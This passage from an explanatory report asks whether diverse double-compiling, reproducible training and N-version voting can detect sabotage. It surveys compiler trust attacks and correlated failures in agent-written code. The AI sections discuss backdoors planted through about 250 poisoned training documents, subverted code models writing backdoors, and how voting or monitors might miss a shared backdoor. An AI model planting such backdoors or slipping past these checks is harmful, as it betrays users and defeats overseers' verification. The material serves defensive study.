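The second demonstration used two small compilers for a form of Lisp, one correct and one malicious, written by Goerigk, a researcher who had modelled Thompson's attack mathematically. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly, and both reproduced themselves exactly from the correct source. They differed only when they compiled a particular login program. DDC, with an existing Lisp system as the checking compiler, produced a file that matched the correct executable but not the malicious one. The differences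 showed that the malicious compiler compared its input with the text of the login program, which serves no purpose in a correct compiler.

Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling at industrial scale by checking the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's compiler. The final files matched, but only after Wheeler had dealt with several obstacles. GCC recorded the name of the folder it was built in, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build process also failed to rebuild one of its libraries at the second stage, so one executable contained the output of two compilers.

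Wheeler had built that copy of GCC specially for the experiment. Earlier attempts to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, had failed because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built that copy. The GCC result therefore shows that DDC can handle a large compiler, but not that the copies people were using at the time were clean.

### GNU Mes

As far as Wheeler knows, the first people besides him to use DDC publicly applied it to GNU Mes, a small program for building an operating system from as little existing software as possible. According to GNU, Mes consists of an interpreter for the language Scheme, written in about 5,000 lines of simple C, and a C compiler written in Scheme.

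In December 2019, developers from the GNU Guix, Nix and Debian distributions each built Mes with a different major version of GCC, then used the resulting compilers to build Mes again. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that all three got the same file, bit for bit. Later work produced the same file starting from tcc.

In *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (2020), Wheeler welcomed the result but found the compilers less diverse than one might like. The three original builds all used GCC, and the distributions share other important software, including the Linux kernel. A subversion present in all three versions of GCC could have gone unnoticed. The tcc build reduces this risk, although Wheeler described the published details as sketchy. The developers said they hoped to add Clang and Microsoft's C compiler, which would make the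 test much stronger.

### Three starting compilers for Go

If DDC with one checking compiler gives a mismatch, the user cannot tell which of the two compilers caused it. *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds* (Skrimstad, 2018) used three starting compilers to get around this.

Skrimstad built the official compiler for the Go language from clean source three times, each time starting with a different compiler. The first was an earlier official Go compiler, the second was the separately written Go compiler in GCC, and the third was a copy of the official compiler that Skrimstad had infected with a self-reproducing alteration. The first two builds were identical, and the third was different.

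The compiler whose output differs from the others is probably the infected one, but Skrimstad points out that the others could all contain the same alteration, leaving it as the only clean one. Matching outputs are stronger evidence when the compilers have little in common. Skrimstad also knew in advance which compiler was infected, so this experiment demonstrates the method but does not measure how often it would identify an unknown attack.

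### DDC in automated pipelines

Wheeler did not expect many people to run DDC themselves, and suggested that trusted organisations could run it and publish the results. Automation makes this more practical, since DDC can be a step in a build pipeline, a service that many projects use to rebuild and test their software after each change.

In *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, a master's project at the Swedish university KTH, Christensen automated DDC for tcc and released the checked compiler as ready-made packages. Its code, chains-project's *ddc4cd* (2025), runs on GitHub Actions, a widely used pipeline service. A pipeline for a compiler like GCC would take considerably more work, because tcc is small and Wheeler had already worked out how to make its binaries match under DDC.

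### Reproducible builds

DDC depends on reproducible builds. If compiling the same source twice with the same tools gives different files, a bit-for-bit comparison cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary variation. Skrimstad lists common causes of such variation:

- The build records the current time or the name of the working folder.
- Several parts compile at once, and their order in the output depends on which finishes first.
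- The computer lists the source files in an arbitrary order, or sorts them according to the user's language settings.
- The compiler uses random numbers, for example to make up internal names.

Most of these causes have simple remedies, such as sorting the files or using the same random numbers each time, but someone has to find and fix each one. Skrimstad had to build the Go compiler in the same folder every time and leave two folders of temporary files out of the comparison.

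Reproducible builds are useful even without DDC, because anybody can rebuild a program and check that the official copy came from the published source. In 2015, developers using a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, unknowingly put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one estimate that Wheeler cites. If those apps had been reproducible, someone who rebuilt them with the genuine Xcode would have seen a difference.

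Reproducible builds have become more common since Wheeler's trouble with Fedora. In 2025, van Baal-Ilić reported that over 95% of Debian's forthcoming release was reproducible on the most common type of PC processor. Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) then announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now excludes from the next release any new package that can't be reproduced and any existing package that stops being reproducible.

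Reproducibility alone does not stop Thompson's attack, since a subverted compiler can give everyone the same result. stikonas.eu's *GNU Mes*, a set of notes for a talk, compares this to making yoghurt, which requires milk and a little of the previous batch. If the previous batch is "evil yoghurt", everyone who follows the recipe gets evil yoghurt, even if the milk (the source code) is clean.

### Bootstrappable builds

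In the yoghurt comparison, DDC is like starting again with yoghurt from another dairy. Bootstrappable builds aim to do without old yoghurt by building a whole system from source, starting from an executable so small that a person can read and understand every byte.

GNU Guix has gone furthest among the distributions discussed here. Its *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain that starts with a 357-byte program for ordinary PC processors. That program builds a series of slightly more capable tools, which build Mes, and Mes then builds tcc. Bootstrappable Builds, the project that promotes the approach, describes an earlier version of the chain that continued from tcc to a very old version of GCC and then to GCC 4.7, the last version that does not need a C++ compiler.

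GNU Guix's build chain starts from 357 bytes, though a ready-made program of about 25 MB still directs the build. By comparison, GNU Guix's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* estimates that Debian starts from about 550 MB of existing executables.

Bootstrapping reduces what a user has to trust at the start, but it takes a long chain of steps, and an undetected alteration early in the chain could affect everything after it. DDC can check a compiler in the middle of the chain against a version built by an unrelated route, as the developers did with Mes. In *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, the developer vagrant (2023) hoped for a bootstrap that would include DDC as a regular step.

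A small project has since tried this for its own programming language. Helix's *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler* describes a nine-step chain that builds the language's compiler from 299 bytes. At one step, GCC and the project's own chain produce identical files. The check covers only that step, and as of the June 2026 announcement, nobody independent of the author had repeated it.

Both methods still require trust in whatever the two builds share. The Helix project lists the operating system, the processor and the computer's memory among these shared parts. However, Andrius Štikonas, quoted in HW42's *diverse double-compilation* (2023), says that a bootstrap can start from a program of about 200 bytes without any operating system, though users must still trust the hardware and its built-in software. For DDC, Wheeler suggests treating the operating system as part of the compiler under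 test and rebuilding both on a different system.

Wheeler also considers extending DDC to hardware, where bit-for-bit comparison has no easy equivalent. Two chips made from the same design differ in small defects, so a strict comparison would report differences even between unsubverted chips. Manufacturers also often keep the exact layout secret, even from the chip's designers.

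## Does diverse double-compiling work for AI models?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) does not work for AI models because it compares two files that should be identical, and separately trained models are not expected to be identical. Researchers have met some of DDC's other requirements, though with drawbacks. They can make a model repeat its answers exactly, and they have reproduced the training of fairly small models bit for bit. DDC still applies to the ordinary compilers that turn AI-written code into executables.

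### Two versions of the analogy

A compiler is both a translator and a file built from source code, so a code model can be compared with it in two ways. McDanel treats the model as the translator. It turns a request into a program, and any harmful behaviour is hidden in its weights, much as Thompson's backdoor was hidden in a compiler's executable.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) treats the model as the built file, everything that went into training as its source, and training as compiling. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only audit left is to check that the stated inputs produce the published weights, as reproducible builds do for ordinary software.

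Both versions describe the problem well. People read one thing but rely on another that they cannot read, and a flaw can pass from one generation of a tool to the next, as it did in the self-modifying agents that Roesner and Kohno contaminated. The remedy, diverse double-compiling, is much harder to transfer to AI models.

### Training data as source code

Wheeler says that DDC "turns an intractable challenge into a normal review process" because developers read source code all the time. But reading an AI model's source is itself intractable.

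*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released the complete pretraining data for a small language model trained on 400 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 2,000 years to read it all. Software can search the data faster, but the searcher has to know what to look for, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger.

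Most developers release far less than this. Hatta points out that a model depends on the training code, data and settings, as well as the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An outsider could not use this information to check the published file, because similar data will not give identical weights.

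### Getting the same answer twice

DDC needs a deterministic parent compiler. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Developers can make a model always take the most likely token, but its answers still vary.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds the first sum back to 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. In a language model, a tiny difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the text after that token may then differ.

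In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. The answer one user gets therefore depends on how busy the server is.

A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman", even though it always chose the most likely token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their results made all 1,000 answers identical.

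This made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. Hatta reports that developers of SGLang, another program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

That fix deals with batch size, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs can also alter an answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses the number of GPUs by keeping the order of additions the same however many share the work. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, though only for the model's linear layers,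 which are one part of the calculation.

Determinism is therefore mostly an engineering and cost problem. It lets someone else rerun a request and confirm that a particular model wrote a particular program. It does not make the model safer, because a subverted deterministic model will write the same backdoor every time it gets the same request.

### Repeating a training run

Repeating a training run is harder, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced and small differences build up. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Even with the same data order, random seed and software, each type of GPU produced different weights.

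One method is meant to let an auditor with different hardware check a company that trains models for clients. The company calculates at a higher precision than it needs and then rounds. Rounding removes most tiny differences, but occasionally a number is so close to the rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and another down. The company records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice where the two might disagree. If the final weights still differ, the two sides compare fingerprints of their intermediate weights to find the first step where they diverged.

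A dishonest company could choose some of those roundings to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because auditors needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn instead made every machine do the arithmetic in the same order and round it in the same way. They trained OPEN-1B on 48 GPUs in about a month and published a fingerprint of the model's state for every step. An auditor can replay one step on an ordinary computer and compare the fingerprints. The computer does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. At the batch size used for most of the run, 400 billion tokens come to roughly 85,000 steps, so the plan is for many auditors to check a few steps each.

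Fixing the order of additions is not enough for the fast, low-precision arithmetic on the newest GPUs, because manufacturers round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by computing exact sums, so the order no longer matters. Exact sums are slow to compute, but the ordinary hardware result is often already exact. The software tests for this with little computation and recalculates the sum exactly when it cannot confirm that the result is exact. Where the test would rarely succeed, the software skips it and uses the exact method.

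The table shows how far each method has got.

| Work | Training repeated | Hardware that gave identical results | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Full training of an image model (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Single steps from the pretraining of a model with 1.6 billion parameters | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs | About five times the cost of standard training |
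| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters | One NVIDIA and one AMD GPU type | 12–61% more time per step on larger inputs |

Developers have reasons besides security to want reproducible training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) compares training runs bit for bit to find software bugs and hardware faults in production systems. Making a run repeatable on exactly the same setup also adds little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which guarantees only this kind of repeatability.

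None of these experiments approaches the scale of the largest commercial models. In June 2026, Hatta considered it unrealistic to require most organisations to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible, and suggested starting with small models and having outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run.

### What a repeated run would show

If an auditor repeats a whole training run and gets the same weights, those weights came from the stated data and code, and nobody added undisclosed documents or edited the weights afterwards. Donaghy and colleagues rightly present this as a way to detect backdoors planted with hidden data.

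The result would not show that the stated data was clean. If the published collection contained 250 poisoned documents, every correct repetition of the training would reproduce the same poisoned model, along with any harmful aims it had picked up in training that no one intended. The OPEN-1B audit covers only pretraining, so a developer who later fine-tuned the model to write code would need to make that stage repeatable too.

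In compiler terms, this is a reproducible build, not DDC. Every audit of OPEN-1B relies on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, so a fault in that library could affect both the original run and the repetition. Getting the same result on hardware from different manufacturers provides some of the diversity that Wheeler recommends, but the two runs still share software.

Agents that rewrite themselves would need more than a repeatable starting point. Hatta proposes a signed, permanent log of every change such an agent makes to itself and every dataset it creates. Hatta also wants each change to preserve the ability to check the next one, but calls this a research target and doubts that any existing design achieves it.

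### Why two models give nothing to compare

Even if an auditor could read all the training data and repeat every calculation, DDC would still lack its central step, the comparison. That step works only because the official parent compiler and the rebuilt one share the same source code, which determines what both should output.

Two code models have no shared source of this kind. Different companies train them on different data, and even one company would get different weights if it shuffled its data. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the data order altered a model considerably more than changing the type of GPU did.

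The request does not determine a single correct program either. If a user asks two honest models for a function that sorts a list, one might write out a sorting method and the other might call a library. Both functions could be correct without sharing a line. Such a mismatch is expected, so it is not evidence of sabotage. A more precise specification would narrow down what the function does, but it would still allow many different programs.

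Checking several models against each other therefore requires comparing something other than bytes, such as what the programs do when they run. McDanel proposes using each model to score how plausible the others' code is. Such comparisons may be useful, but Wheeler's theorem doesn't cover them because it depends on exact equality.

### Compilers beneath AI-written code

Code that a model writes in C or Rust still has to go through a compiler, and a subverted compiler can add a backdoor to it as easily as to code written by a person. DDC can test that compiler regardless of who wrote the programs it compiles.

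DDC can also test a compiler that a model wrote, because it is an ordinary program with source code. Claude's C Compiler is written in Rust, so it does not compile itself, and its parent in Wheeler's sense is a Rust compiler. To test a copy of it, a user would need a second compiler that can build that Rust compiler. A match would show that the copy corresponds to its 100,000 lines of source, which somebody would still have to read.

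### AI-written compilers as second compilers

AI may make it easier to obtain the second compiler that DDC needs. Wheeler noted that defenders could write their own. That used to be a large project, but Claude's C Compiler cost less than $20,000. The code it generates runs slowly, but this hardly matters for a compiler used only for checking. If it mistranslates the parent compiler, the likely result is a false alarm.

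However, a compiler for C alone would have limited use. Current versions of GCC must be built with a C++ compiler, so it could compile only older versions of GCC or small compilers written in C, such as tcc. Whether an AI-written compiler would work well in a real DDC test is an open question.

It is also unclear whether such a compiler would be diverse enough. Wheeler wanted the two compilers to share neither code nor a common ancestor. Ideally, no version of the compiler under test would ever have compiled the checking compiler. Claude's C Compiler may fall short of this ideal as a check on LLVM-based compilers, because it is written in Rust and Rust compilers commonly use LLVM too.

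Wheeler thinks a new compiler also adds less confidence than an old one, because it could contain triggers for many older compilers.

Wheeler, writing in 2009, did not consider a compiler written by an AI model that had learned from the source code of other compilers. Such a model might repeat their mistakes, or even passages of their code. This should matter less for DDC than for methods that depend on programs failing independently, because the kind of backdoor DDC is designed to detect is missing from the source code, so a model could not have learned it from there. A user who suspects the model itself of sabotage would still have to read the new compiler's source or get a compiler from somewhere else.

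Low code overlap may not show that two programs are independent. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that identifies text encodings, used a coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days. According to Hatta, an analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author still objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent. That dispute was about copyright, but the same doubt applies to a model that has read the compilers it is supposed to check.

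In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) examined a related question using 48 agent-written versions of one program, which was not a compiler. With diverse double-compiling, a user can repeat the test with other compilers rather than rely on an AI-written one alone.

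## Do independently generated programs fail independently?

Programs written separately from the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs, whether people or AI models wrote them. Running several and taking the majority answer still reduces failures, but by much less than it would if the failures were independent. All the experiments concern accidental mistakes. Against sabotage, it matters more whether the same compromise affects every version, and whether anything is still comparing the versions when somebody uses a backdoor.

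### Voting among several versions

N-version programming means running several programs written separately to the same specification and taking the majority answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978, borrowing the idea from hardware, where engineers install spare components in case one breaks. Copies of a program don't protect against bugs, because they all have the same ones. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call different code the natural defence against such bugs.

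Suppose each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three versions each fail on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote goes wrong on about three of those inputs. But if all three fail on exactly the same inputs, the vote goes wrong on all 100, and the two extra programs provide no benefit.

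Some safety-critical systems use this idea with only two programs, which is enough to detect a disagreement but not to settle it by majority vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. A Swedish railway system switches its signals to red when its two programs disagree. Airbus also used diverse software on several later aircraft. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, and that contact helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

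As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure that anyone had attributed to a software design fault in such a system. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, because companies had published little data and a single carefully written program might have done as well.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first rigorous test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from simulated radar data whether a hypothetical anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

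Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. A preliminary analysis found every shared fault in programs from both universities, so the faults were not a product of one university's teaching.

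One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

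Professionals might have done better than students, though Knight and Leveson point out that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

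In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown mathematically why separately written programs should not be expected to fail independently. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and every programmer faces the same hard inputs.

For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average difficulty, *p*. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input is θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

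P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose a tenth of inputs each defeat a program with probability 0.1, and the rest never do:

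- The chance that one program fails is p = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- Independence predicts that two programs fail together with probability p² = 0.0001.
- The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high.
- The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of difficulty.

If one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing too, instead of 1%. Three-way voting would still help, but it would give the wrong result on about 28 inputs in 10,000 instead of three.

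Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a very reliable system might need. In one hypothetical case, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but the system would need 17 under the distribution of difficulty they assumed.

Adding more versions can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6. A majority vote among three programs fails with probability 0.648, and with enough voters failure becomes almost certain. Eckhardt and Lee thought a system with many such inputs was highly unlikely, but a common misconception could produce a few.

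Their formula describes the average over many pairs of programs. Two particular programs may do much better, and might never fail on the same input.

### Making the versions differ on purpose

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool of programmers, working in whatever way they choose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method might be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

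P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative.

In the example above, suppose each method has trouble with a tenth of the inputs. If both have trouble with the same tenth, two programs fail together with probability 0.001, as before. If the two sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, and that using different methods reduces joint failures.

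A manager might require each team to use a different programming language or set of tools, hoping they will struggle with different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call this forcing diversity, as opposed to relying on natural variation between people. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also partly undo this diversity.

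### The same experiment with coding agents

Few projects could afford to pay three teams to write the same program, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents, using the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. They generated 69 programs, each from a different combination of harness, model and programming language, using models from several companies and writing in Pascal, Python or Rust. Of these programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

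| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27, by students | 48, by coding agents |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115.36 |

The agents' programs failed together about 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not mean that the agents' programs were more diverse, because one of them failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other, which raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. That program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. Without it, about 30 would be expected, while more than 400 actual shared failures would remain.

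Those shared failures came mostly from one mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are often the same, but if the points are nearly in a line, the circle through all three is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Changing the language or the agent did not prevent this mistake. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different agents. Codex was the only agent whose accepted programs never failed.

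Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Difficulty seems to explain the circle mistake better than ambiguity. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare certain angles, but they classify the circle mistake as an implementation error.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. No failures occurred in 11,844 of the groups (68%), compared with 56% of the single programs.

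The averages make voting look somewhat better than it was for a typical program. The worst program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Voting suppressed that program's failures very well because the other two members of its group usually outvoted it, but voting could not correct the circle mistake when two members shared it. The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, which is also the number of shared failures within each programming language.

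The experiment used only one specification, and each combination produced only one program, so the exact numbers would probably change if somebody repeated it.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then examined how the rest failed on a larger set of tests.

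The average program solved its problem completely in 88% of cases. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. To judge this gain, the researchers calculated it as a fraction of the gain voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. For example, if voting would raise the success rate from 80% to 90% with independent failures but only raises it to 84%, the fraction is 0.4.

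| How the researchers chose the programs | Share of the gain, three programs | Share of the gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One model only | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Voting helped most when the programs came from different models. Using different languages helped less, and changing the prompt made very little difference, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. Voting among three versions that one model wrote in different styles is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

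The choice of models mattered too. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests, while the most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%.

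Shared failures were most common on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem about a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, when the correct answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

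The researchers did not include the largest commercial models, and they left out problems that were very easy or very hard for earlier models. Newer models would solve many more of these problems, leaving fewer failures of any kind, but it is unclear whether the remaining failures would be more independent. Nogueira and colleagues argue that short, precisely specified problems are a best case, and that larger software is unlikely to do better.

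### Wrong answers that models share

Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

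Models from the same company or with the same underlying design gave more similar wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

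For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models. The programming study counted two programs as sharing a failure if they failed the same test, even with different wrong outputs, whereas the multiple-choice study would not count different wrong answers as agreement. The programming study also had only 12 models, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. Both studies nevertheless found clear correlation between different companies' models.

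Shared errors limit what a larger panel can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing models with less correlated errors may not help much if the models are less accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 models with published weights and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, such as two companies' product lines, reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of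 false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading their judgements, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the chance that both members of a pair are wrong is the product of their error rates plus a term for how correlated their errors are. A pair with less correlated errors may therefore be no safer if one member is wrong more often.

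### Comparison on test inputs

These findings do not apply directly to sabotage. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, and their calculation depends on how often each input occurs in use. An attacker can supply a trigger deliberately, however rarely it would occur by chance.

Differential testing, which compares several versions on test inputs, can easily miss such a trigger, so a version that "never failed" in these experiments could still contain a backdoor.

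The measured correlations do not show how likely two versions are to contain the same backdoor. Two models could share many innocent mistakes even if only one of them is subverted, or make quite different mistakes even if both are.

### Comparison during operation

Comparing versions while they are in use has the advantage of covering the inputs that the attacker actually sends. Suppose three separately written login programs run side by side, and one accepts a secret second password. When the attacker enters it, that program grants access and the other two refuse. The majority vote keeps the attacker out, and the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong.

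*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) presents a security method that compares several variants of one program as they run. A tool generates the variants, so they don't have to be written separately. They behave identically in normal use but differ in a carefully chosen way. The system gives every input to all the variants, and a monitor checks for differences in their behavior. To succeed unnoticed, an attacker has to compromise every variant with the same input.

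One of their examples uses two variants that keep data in separate ranges of memory addresses, so an address that is valid in one variant is invalid in the other. Some attacks make a faulty program read or write at a particular address. Whichever address the attacker chooses, at least one variant will crash, and the monitor will detect the crash.

This guarantee follows from how the variants were built. It does not depend on secret addresses or on separate programmers making different mistakes, but it covers only attacks that supply a complete address. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues later extended the approach to a class of attacks that corrupt a program's data, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*.

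The monitor's reliability also depends on what it compares. In the first prototype, the variants ran on separate machines and the monitor compared only their network replies. It could miss damage to stored data, and harmless differences, such as the time shown on a page, could set off false alarms. The second prototype ran both variants on one machine and compared their requests to the operating system before carrying them out. The system can stop if the variants diverge, so an attack that might have taken control should at worst interrupt the service.

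### When every version has the same backdoor

Variants made from one program offer no protection against a backdoor in that program's logic. If the original login program accepts a second password, so does every variant, and the monitor detects no difference. Comparing separately written programs may work better. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may detect attacks on what an application does, which their own variants would miss. But detection is not guaranteed, and separately written programs often behave differently for innocent reasons.

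The protection from separately written programs depends on how many of them contain the backdoor. With three login programs, the possibilities are as follows:

| Programs that accept the second password | Result of the vote | Visible disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Access refused | Yes |
| Two | Access granted | Yes |
| Three | Access granted | No |

If one subverted model wrote all three programs, they may all contain the same backdoor, however different their code looks. Using models from different companies makes a single point of failure less likely but does not prove the models are independent. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and related models among the things their agents may have shared. Voting also requires every version to keep running, whereas diverse double-compiling needs its second compiler only for a test.

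When two programs outvote a third, either side could be the subverted one. The disagreement might also be harmless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that in industrial systems it can come from a passing hardware fault, or from slight differences between two correct programs. An operator worried about sabotage should still investigate each disagreement instead of letting the vote settle it. This could be manageable for a program like the one in Ron and colleagues' experiment, since 47 of the 48 versions gave a wrong result on fewer than one input in 1,000. Its output is also only 241 true-or-false values, which are much easier to compare than the pages and records a typical web application produces.

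## Can one AI model catch another's backdoors?

AI models catch many planted backdoors but miss some obvious ones, so a program they approve may still contain one. In a 2026 benchmark of executables, the best models found about half of the backdoors. Reported detection rates are much higher for systems that review source code changes, though mostly for attacks that resemble known ones. Because malicious changes are rare, a reviewer's usefulness also depends heavily on how often it flags harmless code.

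### Searching executables for backdoors

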